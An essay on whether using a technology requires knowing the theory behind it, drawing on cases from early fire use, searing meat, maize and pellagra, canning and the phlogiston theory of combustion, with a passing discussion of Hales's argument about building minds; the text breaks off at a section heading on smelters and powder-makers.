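# Whether using a technology requires knowing the theory behind it, with cases from cooking, combustion and flight

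## Using, making, improving and explaining a technology

Historians, economists and philosophers all study the relation between technology and theory. Here, a technology is any repeatable method or device for getting a practical result, which includes both roasting meat over a fire and a jet engine. A theory is a general account of why a process happens that people can use to predict new cases. Technologies have often come before the theories that explain them. People cooked with fire long before chemists could explain burning, and the first aeroplane flew before there was an accepted theory of lift. Such cases raise the question of how much explanation a technology needs, and at what stage. Some writers also take them as precedents for artificial intelligence (AI), where engineers are trying to build thinking machines without an agreed theory of what thinking is.

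### Three scenes and two claims

Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist at the University of Melbourne, argues from three scenes in *The modern phlogiston* (Hales, 2012), a short article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. (Phlogiston was the substance that chemists once thought caused burning, until Antoine Lavoisier showed in the late 1700s that burning is oxidation.) In the first scene, set in 100,000 BCE, someone with a dead animal and a campfire has no idea what fire is but knows that it makes food edible. In the second, set in the early twentieth century, one of the Wright brothers tests shapes in a makeshift wind tunnel, finds that some have less drag and more lift, and eventually flies a few feet. In the third, a hundred years later, a trainee pilot "flies" 16,384 km in a flight simulator and stalls a jetliner over a shopping mall for fun.

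In the cases of the cook and the Wrights, practice came before theory, and according to Hales empirical knowledge normally grows that way. The trainee's case supports the claim that a computed model (a calculation that predicts how a process behaves without the process taking place) is not the thing it models. Hales combines these points to propose that researchers who want general, human-like intelligence should stop looking for it in computers. They should instead build inorganic brain tissue with the electrical signalling and electromagnetic fields of real neurons, and then find out whether and how it works.

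Hales claims that people can build a mind before they understand how minds work, and also that a simulated mind is not a mind. Neither claim depends on the other. An engineer who trains a program on an ordinary computer, with no theory of thought, can cite the examples of the cook and the Wright brothers just as Hales does. Someone else could agree with Hales about simulation and still hold that nobody will build a real mind without first understanding how minds work. The claim about simulation therefore needs a separate argument about computation.

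The historical claim is also less clear than it seems. The cook in the story uses a fire, while the Wright brother designs a machine. Both lack a theory, but the Wright brother knows more, since he has already learned a good deal by testing which shapes produce more lift.

### Five abilities

"Knowing" a technology can mean at least five things: being able to use it, make it, improve it, predict when it will fail, or explain why it works. A wooden front door that sticks in wet weather shows that a person can have some of these abilities without the others.

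Using, making, improving and explaining a technology are different abilities, and a person can have one without having all the others. A six-year-old can use a wooden door, and the joiner who built it can make another. A tenant who has lived with the door for twenty years can predict after two days of rain that it will jam by the weekend, though she can't build a door or explain how rain affects it. Her neighbour can improve the door by planing a few millimetres off the edge. A wood scientist can explain that the door jams because wood takes up moisture from the air and swells, mostly across the grain, but may never have done any woodworking.

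The abilities help one another. A joiner who has heard that wood swells will leave a wider gap on the latch side. But none of them guarantees the others, for the explainer as much as for the child. In *Your Science T-Shirt Doesn't Fly*, Petroski and Denning (2016) argue that knowing Bernoulli's law of 1738, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, is not enough to design a wing, because somebody first has to come up with a wing for the law to apply to.

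Predicting failure should be treated separately from using a technology because the two are so easy to confuse. The tenant's forecasts are good, but they rest on one door in one hallway. That is her tested range, the conditions under which people have tried a method and found that it works. If the landlord varnishes the door or moves it to a house in the desert, her twenty years of experience will help her very little. She may not notice this, which is probably the more serious problem.

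### From habit to theory

When people say that someone managed "without a theory", they often mean only that the last of several steps was missing. The door example also illustrates these steps.

- Habit. The tenant shoves the door with her shoulder when it sticks. She has never put this into words.
- Recipe. She tells a visitor: in wet weather, lift the handle and push near the latch. The visitor can now do it too, and neither of them needs to know why it works.
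- Measured regularity, a numerical relation that people find by testing and can use in design though nobody has explained it. Suppose she hangs a humidity gauge in the hall and notices that the door jams whenever the needle has stood above 75 per cent for two days.
- Causal understanding, which is knowing which changes to a device will change its result, and in which direction. Planing the edge will free the door and oiling the hinges won't. A drier hall would help.
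- Theory. Wood swells as it takes up moisture, and more across the grain than along it. Now she can predict things she has never observed: that the wooden drawers upstairs will stick in the same week, that a steel door wouldn't, that the door will gain more in width than in height.

These steps don't have to come in a strict order. The neighbour with the plane, for example, had causal understanding but no humidity gauge. Know-how is the ability to get a result reliably, whether or not one can say why the method works. It can rest on any of these steps, so it isn't a separate one.

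Talk of "practice before theory" most often leaves out measured regularities, which engineers can use to do a lot without a theory. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic growth*, describes a good early example, a table that Henry Beighton published in 1718 for Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, which drove pumps. The table gave the cylinder diameter needed to raise between 48 and 440 hogsheads of water an hour from depths of 15 to 100 yards. John Desaguliers, who reprinted it in a widely read textbook, reported that it had agreed with every experiment since 1717. Engineers used such tables throughout the eighteenth century, long before physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics, so a mine owner could order an engine of the right size without knowing what heat is.

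In these terms, Hales's cook has a recipe, or perhaps only a habit, while his Wright brother has measurements and a fair amount of causal understanding. Neither has a theory, but saying only that about the Wright brother leaves out most of what he knows.

### Philosophers on knowing how

Philosophers have long argued about these differences, though usually while asking what kind of knowledge a skill is.

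In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes experience from art, by which he means skilled work based on understanding. A person with experience knows that a treatment helped Callias, Socrates and several others when they had a certain disease. Art begins when he concludes from these cases that the treatment helps everyone of a certain constitution who has the disease. Aristotle admits that experience is no less effective than art in practice. Doctors treat individual patients, so a doctor who knows the theory but lacks experience will often fail to cure them. He still ranks art higher because its practitioners know the cause. Ordinary artisans, he says, act from habit without knowing what they are doing, "as, for instance, fire burns" (in the translation on Perseus, an online library). Master craftsmen know the reasons for what they do, and Aristotle takes their ability to teach as a sign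 of that knowledge.

Aristotle conflates knowing a general rule with knowing its cause here. A doctor can teach that "this treatment helps bilious patients with this disease" without giving a cause, just as a grandparent can teach a recipe. The ability to teach therefore shows that someone has got past bare habit, but not that they have reached an explanation.

The modern debate starts with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that doing something intelligently means consulting truths about how to do it and then acting on them. On this view, he remarks, a chef would have to recite his recipes to himself before he could cook. Ryle's main objection is that the view leads to a regress. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they have to pick the relevant rule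 out of thousands and see how it fits the case. If doing anything well required first considering a rule well, they would need a further rule for that, and another for that one, and nobody could ever begin. He concludes that "efficient practice precedes the theory of it."

In an earlier lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a good chess-player who tells a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them by heart but still plays stupidly, because he can't see which maxim applies. Conversely, a girl may be a clever cook without ever having considered a general proposition about which actions lead to which results. Mrs Beeton, the author of a famous English cookery book, drew her recipes from the practice of people who could already cook, and the recipes are useful mainly to learners. Ryle distinguishes the cook's skill from the drilled tricks that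 a circus seal performs perfectly, because a skilled person notices mistakes and corrects them.

Ryle and Hales use the word "theory" in different senses, so Ryle's argument doesn't prove Hales's historical claim. Ryle's theory of cooking is the cookery book, which states the rules that good cooks follow. Hales says cooks did without a different theory, the chemistry of combustion. Ryle's regress, if it works, shows that some practice has to come before any statement of its rules. It is irrelevant to whether the chemistry had to come late. Its late arrival is a historical fact that could have been different, and the history might be different for other technologies.

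Half a century later, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the question in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that know-how is a species of knowledge of facts. As Rusu (2025) states their condition in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, a person knows how to do something if, for some relevant way of doing it, the person knows that this is a way for him or her to do it. The obvious objection is Ryle's regress, and the usual reply is that the regress does not start if people can act on a fact without first contemplating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* credits this reply to Carl Ginet, who observed that people leaving a room act automatically on their knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without putting it into words in their heads. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, attributes the resistance to his view to the mistaken idea that factual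 knowledge is contemplative by nature.

A harder objection is that knowing such facts doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner now knows this fact but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that a person who knows how to swim grasps the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching a swimmer doesn't supply. Many critics find this obscure, or suspect that it is just skill under another name. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, thinks that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take the proposal seriously. Philosophers are still arguing about it.

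The question about technology doesn't depend on who is right about the nature of skill, because either way knowing that a method works is different from knowing why it works. Even if Stanley and Williamson are entirely right, the fact they credit to the cook is only that holding meat over a fire, in this manner and for about this long, is a way for her to make it edible. A chemist knows what happens in the meat and in the flame, and can work out from that which other methods would do the same job. The cook can know her fact without knowing any of this. Medicine has cases between skill and science. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the knowledge that penicillin cures bacterial infection, which isn't obviously a skill, and isn't science in Aristotle's strict sense of knowing what could not be otherwise. A doctor can know this and prescribe penicillin without being able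 to say what it does to a bacterium.

### Mokyr's narrow base

Mokyr has given the most influential historical account of that gap's drawbacks. He asks why the inventions of eighteenth-century Britain led to lasting economic growth when earlier bursts of invention had petered out. He divides useful knowledge into knowledge of what is true, which he calls propositional, and knowledge of what to do, which he calls prescriptive. An Independent Institute review of his book *The Gifts of Athena* gives the theory of flight as an example of the first and how to build a steam engine as an example of the second. He calls the propositional knowledge behind a technique its epistemic base. Mokyr argues that before the Industrial Revolution this base was very narrow for every technique in use. People made good iron without metallurgy and good dyes without organic chemistry.

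Mokyr doesn't think that a narrow base of knowledge prevents invention, since trial and error or luck can produce a new technique. But it slows the many small improvements and adaptations that later make the technique much more productive, and makes them more expensive. Someone who knows why a device works can more easily find its faults and fit it to new uses. Above all, they know what will not work, which saves many experiments. The article *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity* quotes Mokyr's extreme cases, the inventors who wasted their resources on perpetual-motion machines and on trying to make gold from base metals.

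Mokyr's claim is compatible with Hales's because it is about improving a technology, whereas Hales's examples are about using one and making the first one that works. Peter Denning, a computer scientist, makes a similar distinction in a column for Communications of the ACM. He says that engineers harness an effect before anyone fully knows the regularities behind it, and that scientists optimise it and make it more reliable once it has proved useful. He also agrees with Petroski that it is hard to find any field where the science preceded the engineering. That seems too strong, since Mokyr names chlorine bleaching, the lightning rod and the miners' safety lamp as techniques that scientists did develop, though he agrees that such successes were few.

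Part of Mokyr's evidence that a narrow base of knowledge slows improvement is a thought experiment. He asks readers to imagine the West keeping the engines and wrought iron of 1800 and taking them little further, much as the fifteenth century had done with the printing press and the three-masted ship. The timing fits, since the main advances of 1760 to 1800 owed little to science and the later ones owed more and more, but Mokyr himself says that historians have found it hard to connect particular breakthroughs with particular discoveries. His best single case can be used to support either side. In 1786 three leading French scientists established the chemical properties of steel, but nothing practical came of it at the time, and one historian commented that only people who already knew how to make steel could have understood the paper. Mokyr replies that steelmaking could hardly have advanced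 without the knowledge that carbon content determines the character of the metal. That is plausible, but the knowledge had no practical use for many years, until Henry Bessemer and Robert Mushet.

Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, points out that this influential thesis had never been tested directly. Koschnick sets out to test it by estimating how far each kind of knowledge spilled over into innovation in England between 1600 and 1800.

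The claim is also hard to test on single technologies because Mokyr counts so much as part of the epistemic base. He includes catalogues of phenomena and regularities that people could rely on without understanding the underlying process, so Beighton's table is part of the epistemic base of the steam engine. Under that definition, a technique that engineers improved quickly by measurement alone is not a counterexample, because the measurements were the base. The claim is riskier and more interesting if it is about theory in particular. In that version, tables and causal understanding stop being enough past some point, and improvement slows until somebody can explain why the technology works.

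## Cooking with fire before chemistry

The cook in Hales's first scene has a campfire, but Hales doesn't say where it came from. The cook may have lit it, or somebody may have carried a burning branch home from a wildfire and kept it burning. Lighting a fire takes knowledge that keeping one going doesn't, and early humans seem to have kept fires long before the earliest evidence that they could light them.

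### Keeping a fire and lighting one

Some of the oldest evidence of people using fire comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. *Scientists Discover the Oldest Evidence of Opportunistic and Recurrent Fire Use* (2026), a press release from Spain's National Museum of Natural Sciences (MNCN-CSIC), reports that researchers found burnt bones of small mammals about 30 metres inside the cave, in a layer between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old. The bones came from pellets that owls had dropped on the cave floor. The researchers think *Homo erectus*, an early human species, brought in fire from outside and used the pellets as fuel. They rule out a wildfire because the bones lay so deep in the cave, and a single accident because the burning recurs in layers tens of thousands of years apart. They also think *Homo erectus* couldn't make fire, and they have found no evidence of cooking at the site.

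Cooking appears at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel around 790,000 years ago, where charred food plants and fish lie among the remains of repeated fires. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Sparking ancient fires*, points out that nothing at the site shows how anyone started those fires.

*Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 93 hunter-gatherer groups. When ethnographers described them in recent times, several of these groups used fire but did not know how to make it. The Onges and the Yuquí collected natural fire and kept it going for as long as they could. Anyone whose fire went out borrowed a burning stick from a neighbour. The Sirionó said that their people had once made fire by friction but had forgotten how, and when all their fires went out they raided a nearby settlement for a new one. The northern Aché could remember only some of the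 steps for making fire.

Keeping a fire is a skill too. According to Arinyo i Prats and colleagues, a group that depends on wildfire has to find one, choose a good ember, carry it home without burning the carrier or letting the ember die, dry and store kindling, pick a sheltered spot, stack the wood properly, and add more without cutting off the air. They doubt that anyone could work out all of these steps alone, so each generation has to learn them from the last.

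A group can therefore forget how to use fire. At seven Neanderthal-era sites, archaeologists have found fewer burnt stone tools in layers from cold periods than in layers from warmer ones, even though people need fire more in the cold. Dennis Sandgathe had proposed that some Neanderthals depended on fires started by lightning, which is rarer in cold, dry climates. He and his colleagues built a simple model to find out whether a group could lose such a useful skill. In the model, the number of people who know how to use fire shrinks exponentially between wildfires, a pattern borrowed from studies of how people forget resuscitation training. The number returns to its maximum at the next wildfire unless it has already fallen below one, in which case the group has lost the skill.

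With N experts at the start and a forgetting rate k, the number left after a time t is N·e^(−kt), so the skill survives any gap shorter than ln(N)/k. Because of the logarithm, extra experts help little: going from 10 to 20 lengthens the survivable gap by only about 30 per cent, while halving the forgetting rate doubles it. One unusually long gap is enough to end the skill, however short the others are. This fits the team's finding that irregular gaps were by far the strongest cause of loss and the number of experts was the weakest. Over most of the values they tried, losing the skill was more likely than keeping it.

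The model assumes that the group relied on wildfire and had no neighbours to borrow from, so it can show only that the loss is plausible. Hawks rejects as "Poppycock" the idea that early humans spent hundreds of thousands of years tending lightning fires. He thinks people who use fire daily mostly start new fires from saved coals and light one from scratch only when they have to, which would explain why evidence of fire-lighting is so hard to find in the ground.

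### Pyrite at Barnham

A campfire looks much the same however it started, so archaeologists who want to know whether people could make fire look for fire-making tools. Until recently the oldest known fire-making tools were about 50,000 years old. In *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, Sorensen, Claud and Soressi (2018) studied wear on Neanderthal handaxes from several sites in France. Handaxes are large flint tools flaked on both faces, and dozens of these had patches of impact marks and fine scratches running along their length. The researchers made replicas and struck them with various hard stones. Glancing blows with pyrite, an iron mineral that sparks when struck against flint, left comparable marks. They saw no pyrite residue on the ancient tools, so the identification rests on the wear.

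In December 2025 *Nature* published a find that may be some 350,000 years older. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) reports on a disused clay pit at Barnham in Suffolk, England. According to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, the team found heat-shattered flint in 2014 but couldn't rule out a natural fire. Three years later they found pyrite but couldn't tell whether it had got there naturally. Then in 2021 the senior author, Nick Ashton of the British Museum, noticed reddened clay in a part of the pit that everyone had long overlooked.

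The reddened patch was about 55 by 30 centimetres and up to 8 centimetres thick, though quarrying had cut off one side. In that part of the pit, 76 per cent of the stone artefacts showed damage from heat, including four handaxes and 19 flakes.

Davis and colleagues used four tests to determine whether a wildfire could have reddened the clay. Under the microscope, they identified the red colour as haematite, which forms when iron-rich sediment is heated. The haematite was spread evenly through the clay, so the clay had reddened in place. Samples from nearby showed no signs of heating. Infrared measurements indicated that parts of the sediment had reached more than 750 °C.

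For the magnetic test, the team heated unburnt clay from the site in a laboratory, since heating changes the magnetic minerals in clay. The samples that best matched the ancient clay in minerals and grain size had been heated 12 or more times, for four hours each, at 400 or 600 °C. Repeated burning on one small spot is more typical of people than of wildfires. However, the ancient clay was much less magnetic than the laboratory samples, which the team attributes to unheated clay that washed in afterwards. They conclude that there were several short fires but don't say how many.

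The chemical test measured polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, compounds that form when wood burns. The lighter ones drift a long way and make up most of the traces left by wildfires, while the heavier ones tend to stay near the fire. Of nine samples, only the one from the reddened patch contained more heavy compounds than light ones. The unburnt clay beside it had the usual mix left by fires across the region.

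Ségolène Vandevelde, an archaeologist who reviewed the manuscript, writes in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2025) that no single test would have been convincing, but that together they make a strong case for repeated fire use by people. The age also seems secure. The fires burned on a soil above debris from an ice age that ended about 427,000 years ago, and the team uses the layers' geology and fossils to date them to the warm period that followed. Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025) gives the burnt sediments an age of around 415,000 years.

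So far this is evidence that people at Barnham kept a fire in one place. The claim that they could light it depends on two small fragments of pyrite. Davis and colleagues argue that someone must have brought them, because pyrite is extremely rare in the area. Geologists had examined more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region, over 33,000 of them from around Barnham, without finding any pyrite. Later peoples in many parts of the world used pyrite to strike sparks, and it's hard to think of another reason for carrying it to a camp.

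The link between the pyrite and the hearth is weaker than some headlines suggested. One fragment lay about 45 metres east of the hearth, near other heated flint. The other lay on the surface of the old soil and may have moved since its owner dropped it. Both have turned into iron oxide, and the team identified them by the crystal structure that remains. Hawks adds that even genuine pyrite can't show that people lit this particular fire, only that they were probably familiar with the method. Vandevelde recommended publication, but notes in her review that no flint with striking wear turned up, and that calling the pyrite solid proof without one goes a little too far.

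Other specialists disagree about how strongly the evidence supports deliberate fire-lighting. In *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025), Wil Roebroeks of Leiden University praises the analysis of the site but thinks the team "seem to be stretching the evidence" on this point. Sandgathe, who doubts many claims of this kind, found the paper "quite compelling", though he thinks fire-making would still have been exceedingly rare at the time.

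The French handaxes show the wear, but no pyrite was found with them, while Barnham has pyrite but no tools with that wear. Somebody at Barnham probably knew how to strike fire, but nobody can yet say how common the knowledge was. Marie Soressi, a co-author of the French study, told Science News that people may well have invented the skill and then lost it, because there were so few of them. The evidence from Barnham also doesn't show when people first lit a fire. The archaeologist Andreu Ollé says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* that he believes rubbing plant materials together is an easier way to make fire than striking pyrite. Wooden tools for this would usually have rotted away.

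### What a fire-maker has to know

Making fire with pyrite takes a good deal of knowledge. The fire-maker has to recognise the mineral and know where to get it, and people around Barnham had to travel for it. She has to strike it at an angle so that the sparks land on the tinder, and the tinder has to be something a spark can set smouldering. In Refractor's *Neanderthals were actually making fire 400,000 years ago*, Ashton says that certain dried fungi work particularly well. She then puts the smouldering tinder into something like a bundle of dry grass and blows on it gently until it flames.

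Davis and colleagues write that the finds indicate "an understanding of the properties of pyrite". Most of that understanding is causal. The fire-maker knows that damp tinder will fail and that blowing will help, and she can fix the problem when the fire won't catch. She doesn't need to know that the spark is a fleck of pyrite burning in the air, or that blowing helps because it supplies oxygen, which nobody knew about until the eighteenth century.

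Neanderthals may have improved the method. Sorensen and colleagues mention that late Neanderthals collected manganese dioxide, a black mineral that, when powdered and mixed with wood, lowers the temperature at which the wood ignites by about 100 °C. Archaeologists had usually taken the lumps for pigment, and their use in lighting fires remains a conjecture. If it is right, Neanderthals noticed that the powder made tinder catch more easily and used it without knowing any chemistry.

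Experience of this kind can mislead people in unfamiliar conditions. People who use fires in open or draughty shelters learn to let in air when they see smoke. This rule fails in a sealed room heated by glowing embers, which give off very little smoke. Embers that are short of oxygen produce carbon monoxide, which has no smell and can kill everyone asleep in the room. Someone relying on the rule might bring embers inside on a cold night and close the entrance, believing it safe because there is so little smoke. Someone who knows what burning does to the air could have predicted the danger before anyone died.

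### Searing meat for the wrong reason

A cook can also have a false explanation and still cook well. In 1847 the German chemist Justus von Liebig published research on the chemistry of meat. He thought much of its nourishment was in the juices, and that fierce heat at the start of cooking would harden the protein near the surface into a shell that kept them in. Cookery writers took up the idea, and many cooks still say that searing a steak "seals in the juices".

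Anyone with a kitchen scale can test this by searing one of two similar pieces of meat, cooking both to the same internal temperature, and comparing how much weight each lost. If Liebig was right, the seared piece should have lost less. Researchers made such comparisons in the 1930s and found that seared roasts lost as much weight as the others, or more. The crust isn't waterproof, and high heat makes the outer layers shrink and squeeze out juice, which sizzles as it boils away in the pan.

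Yet cooks were right to sear their meat, because searing improves its flavour. The French chemist Louis-Camille Maillard described the reactions behind this in 1912, when he heated sugars with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and saw the mixtures turn brown. Maillard was more interested in biology than in cooking, and other chemists took several more decades to work out how such reactions give roast meat, toast and coffee much of their colour and flavour.

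Liebig's false explanation did little damage because a cook following either account would get the pan very hot. The practical advice differs only in details. On Liebig's account the searing has to come first, since a shell that forms at the end can't hold juice that has already escaped. Browning reactions work at either stage, so a cook can roast the meat gently and brown it afterwards. They go much faster well above the boiling point of water, and a wet surface stays close to 100 °C until it dries. A cook who knows this will pat the steak dry first, which Liebig's theory gives no reason to do.

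A technique's good results are therefore poor evidence for the explanation that comes with it. Generations of cooks could have cited excellent roasts in support of Liebig, but those roasts would have been just as good if he were wrong. Only weighing the meat tested a prediction that could have proved the sealing theory false.

### Maize without the lime

Maize shows what can happen when people adopt a recipe but leave out a step that seems unnecessary. For more than 3,000 years, cooks in Mexico and Central America have simmered the dried grain in water with lime, an alkaline mineral used in mortar, and left it to soak. Many peoples farther north used wood ash, which is also alkaline. The treatment loosens the tough hulls and turns the grain into a dough that holds together, so cooks had good reasons for it that they could see and feel.

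Cooking maize with an alkali also frees its niacin, a B vitamin that is mostly chemically bound in the grain in a form people can't digest. Cooks couldn't see this happen. There is no sign that those who kept up the practice knew it protected their health, and they didn't need to know this to benefit from it.

Europeans brought maize home after 1492 but did not adopt the practice of treating it with lime. They were happy to eat maize as porridge, and their mills could deal with the hulls, which as far as anyone could tell was the same job the lime did. But in places where poor people came to live on maize and little else, a new disease appeared. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described it in Asturias in 1735, and Italian doctors later named it pellagra, meaning "rough skin". It begins with a rash on sun-exposed skin and progresses to diarrhoea, dementia and often death.

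Doctors suspected maize fairly early, but many blamed mould or some poison in spoiled grain. After pellagra broke out across the southern United States in the early 1900s, others argued that it was an infection. Both ideas were sensible given what people knew, since spoiled food does make people ill and pellagra did cluster in crowded, poor places.

In 1914 the United States Public Health Service put Joseph Goldberger in charge of investigating pellagra. He noticed that patients in asylums got the disease while the nurses and attendants who worked among them didn't, which is hard to explain if it is contagious. He also noticed that the staff ate better. Goldberger arranged for orphanages in Mississippi and an asylum in Georgia to serve more milk, eggs, meat and beans, and pellagra almost disappeared from them. He then tried to produce the disease in eleven prisoners at a Mississippi prison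 farm, whom the governor had promised pardons. They lived for months on a diet made up largely of maize, white flour, rice and sugar, and six developed the rash. Some doctors still insisted that pellagra was an infection, so Goldberger and his colleagues injected themselves with patients' blood and swallowed capsules containing patients' scabs and excrement, and none of them got the disease.

By then Goldberger could prevent pellagra, and he later found that cheap brewer's yeast also prevented it. When he died in 1929, he still didn't know what the missing substance was. In 1937 the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin cured a similar disease in dogs with nicotinic acid, a form of niacin, and doctors soon used it to cure people.

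Besides getting niacin from lime-treated maize, the body can make it from tryptophan, an amino acid that is scarce in maize but supplied by beans, milk and meat. Mexican farmers ate beans with their tortillas, and a well-fed Italian could eat polenta every day without harm. Untreated maize became dangerous when people ate almost nothing else, which no one could have learned from the recipe either.

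More than two centuries passed between Europe's adoption of maize and Casal's description of pellagra, and about two more before Elvehjem's discovery. Nobody needed a full theory of nutrition in the meantime. It would have been enough to know that the lime did something for health, or even just to treat an unexplained step as possibly important. A cook who has only a recipe can't tell which steps she can safely replace, because she doesn't know everything each step does.

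### Appert's bottles and the size of the tin

Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, knew that his method of preserving food worked because he had spent years trying it on meat, vegetables, fruit and milk. He published it in 1810 in return for a payment from the French government. The cook packs the food into a glass bottle, corks it tightly, stands it in boiling water for a time that depends on the food, and lets it cool unopened. Appert gave times for many foods, and the food he bottled kept for months or years.

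The chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac examined the contents of Appert's bottles and found no oxygen in the air left inside. He concluded that oxygen spoils food and that Appert's process worked by removing it. This was a reasonable inference from his measurement, and it fitted the common observation that food in a badly sealed bottle goes off. Half a century later, Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause such spoilage. Heat kills the microbes inside the bottle, and the seal keeps new ones out.

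The two explanations differ most on the size of the container. If spoilage comes from air, a large tin with a good seal is as safe as a small one. If it comes from living things in the food, the heat has to reach all of them, including those in the middle. By about 1850 the British navy was buying preserved meat in tins, some much bigger than the early ones, and it had to condemn large quantities of rotten meat from a contractor named Stephan Goldner. Historians often blame the large tins, whose centres had never got hot enough. Contemporaries also accused Goldner of packing offal, so size may not account for every bad tin. But a manufacturer who believed that keeping air out prevented spoilage would have had no reason to worry about the size of the tins.

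Appert's case shows that people can know a method works without knowing when it will stop working. He had excellent evidence that his bottles kept, but all of it came from containers and boiling times like his own. A manufacturer who ordered a bigger tin could not have learned from the recipe that he was going outside the range Appert had tested.

Canners kept adjusting their cooking times by trial and error, and cans kept spoiling. In the 1890s Samuel Prescott, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Lyman Underwood, whose family owned a canning business, studied spoiled clams, lobster and sweetcorn. They found bacteria whose spores, a dormant and very tough form, had survived the cooking. They also found that heat reached the centre of a packed can slowly. A canner therefore had to know how much heat would kill the spores and how long that much heat took to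 reach the part of the can that warms up last.

Modern canners keep the two quantities apart. For low-acid foods such as meat, peas and beans, the most dangerous microbe is *Clostridium botulinum*, the source of the poison that causes botulism. Suppose that 0.21 minutes at 121 °C kills 90 per cent of its spores. One spore in ten survives the first 0.21 minutes, one in a hundred survives the second, and so on. After n such reductions, the surviving fraction is 10⁻ⁿ. Canners aim for twelve:

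12 × 0.21 minutes = 2.52 minutes

About two and a half minutes at 121 °C leaves one spore in a trillion alive. If every can started with a thousand spores, roughly one can in a billion would still contain a live one. The 2.5 minutes start only once the heat has reached the slowest-heating point of the can.

Lower temperatures also kill the spores, but much more slowly. The time needed rises roughly tenfold for every 10 °C drop in temperature. Twelve tenfold reductions in botulism spores take about 25 minutes at 111 °C and more than four hours at 101 °C, roughly the temperature of boiling water. Two hours of boiling would therefore achieve fewer than six. Appert's method was more reliable against ordinary spoilage than against botulism, and canners now use pressurized steam to reach higher temperatures. Boiling is usually enough for acidic foods, such as most fruit, because the spores can't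 grow in them.

With these numbers, a canner can adapt the process to a different size of tin. Heat has to soak into solid food from the outside, and the time this takes rises with the square of the distance. If the centre of a small tin of beef reaches 115 °C after 50 minutes in the steam, the centre of a tin of the same shape that is twice as wide and twice as tall will take about 200 minutes. After 50 minutes, it will be only as hot as the small tin's centre was after twelve and a half. The target at the centre stays the same, so the canner calculates a new heating time and checks it with a thermometer inside a test can. Appert's instruction combined both quantities in a single boiling time, so it was right only for bottles like his.

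The canner still doesn't need to know what heat does to the molecules in a spore. Both the 0.21 minutes and the tenfold rule came from measurement. But nobody would have thought to count survivors without first knowing that living things were causing the trouble. With that theory, canners knew what to measure and could do the rest by experiment.

Gay-Lussac's explanation was more dangerous than Liebig's because it could lead people to take the absence of oxygen as a sign that food was safe. *Clostridium botulinum* grows only where there is little or no oxygen, so an airtight tin of underheated meat would have passed his test while giving the bacterium ideal conditions to grow.

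## Combustion and engines before the right theory

Liebig and Gay-Lussac each had a false explanation of one process. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists had a false theory of burning in general, but people still smelted iron, lit lamps and made gunpowder. The steam engine, which spread in the same century, only partly fits the description writers often give of it, as a machine that worked long before anyone could explain it.

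### Phlogiston and oxygen

The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory of phlogiston in the early 1700s. He held that everything that burns contains phlogiston and gives it off as it burns. Under this theory, a candle under a jar goes out because air can absorb only so much phlogiston, and charcoal must be almost pure phlogiston because it leaves hardly any ash.

Stahl applied the same idea to metals. Tin heated in air crumbles into a powder, which chemists called a calx. Stahl thought the tin had lost its phlogiston, leaving the calx. He thought smelting reversed this, with charcoal passing its phlogiston to the ore and turning it into metal. The theory treated burning, rusting and smelting as versions of one process. Chemists still do, but they now describe that process differently.

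Phlogiston theory could not easily explain why metals gain weight when they turn into calx. A hundred grams of tin can become about 127 grams of calx, though the theory held that the tin lost phlogiston in the process. Chemists had known about such gains since the seventeenth century. Robert Boyle heated tin in a sealed glass vessel, opened it, found that the tin had got heavier, and concluded that particles of fire had passed through the glass. Supporters of phlogiston could reply that something heavier came in as the phlogiston left, and a few suggested that phlogiston had negative weight.

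In 1774 Lavoisier repeated Boyle's experiment but weighed the vessel before he opened it. If fire had come through the glass, the sealed vessel should have gained weight, and it hadn't. When he opened it, air rushed in, and the vessel gained about as much weight as the tin had. The tin must have taken something from the air inside.

Joseph Priestley, an English chemist who believed in phlogiston, heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He thought the gas was air without phlogiston, which could therefore absorb more phlogiston than ordinary air could. Lavoisier heard about this from Priestley and then ran the process in both directions. He heated mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. About 8 cubic inches of the air disappeared, 45 grains of red calx formed, and the remaining air put out candles. When he heated the calx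 more strongly, he got back 41.5 grains of mercury and 7 to 8 cubic inches of Priestley's gas, which weighed roughly the missing 3.5 grains. Mixing this gas with the spent air gave ordinary air again. Lavoisier later named the gas oxygen.

The phlogiston theory still had some successes. Priestley heated lead calx in "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, and got metallic lead while the gas vanished, as expected if the gas was phlogiston. Lavoisier could explain this only once he knew that hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water. The hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to form water, which Priestley had missed because he collected his gases over water. Most chemists had switched to Lavoisier's theory by 1800, but Priestley never did.

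Lavoisier replaced the phlogiston theory, but his own theory included another weightless substance, a fluid of heat that he called caloric. He thought oxygen gas was full of it and that burning released it. The same mistake later appeared in the theory of engines.

### What smelters and powder-makers gained

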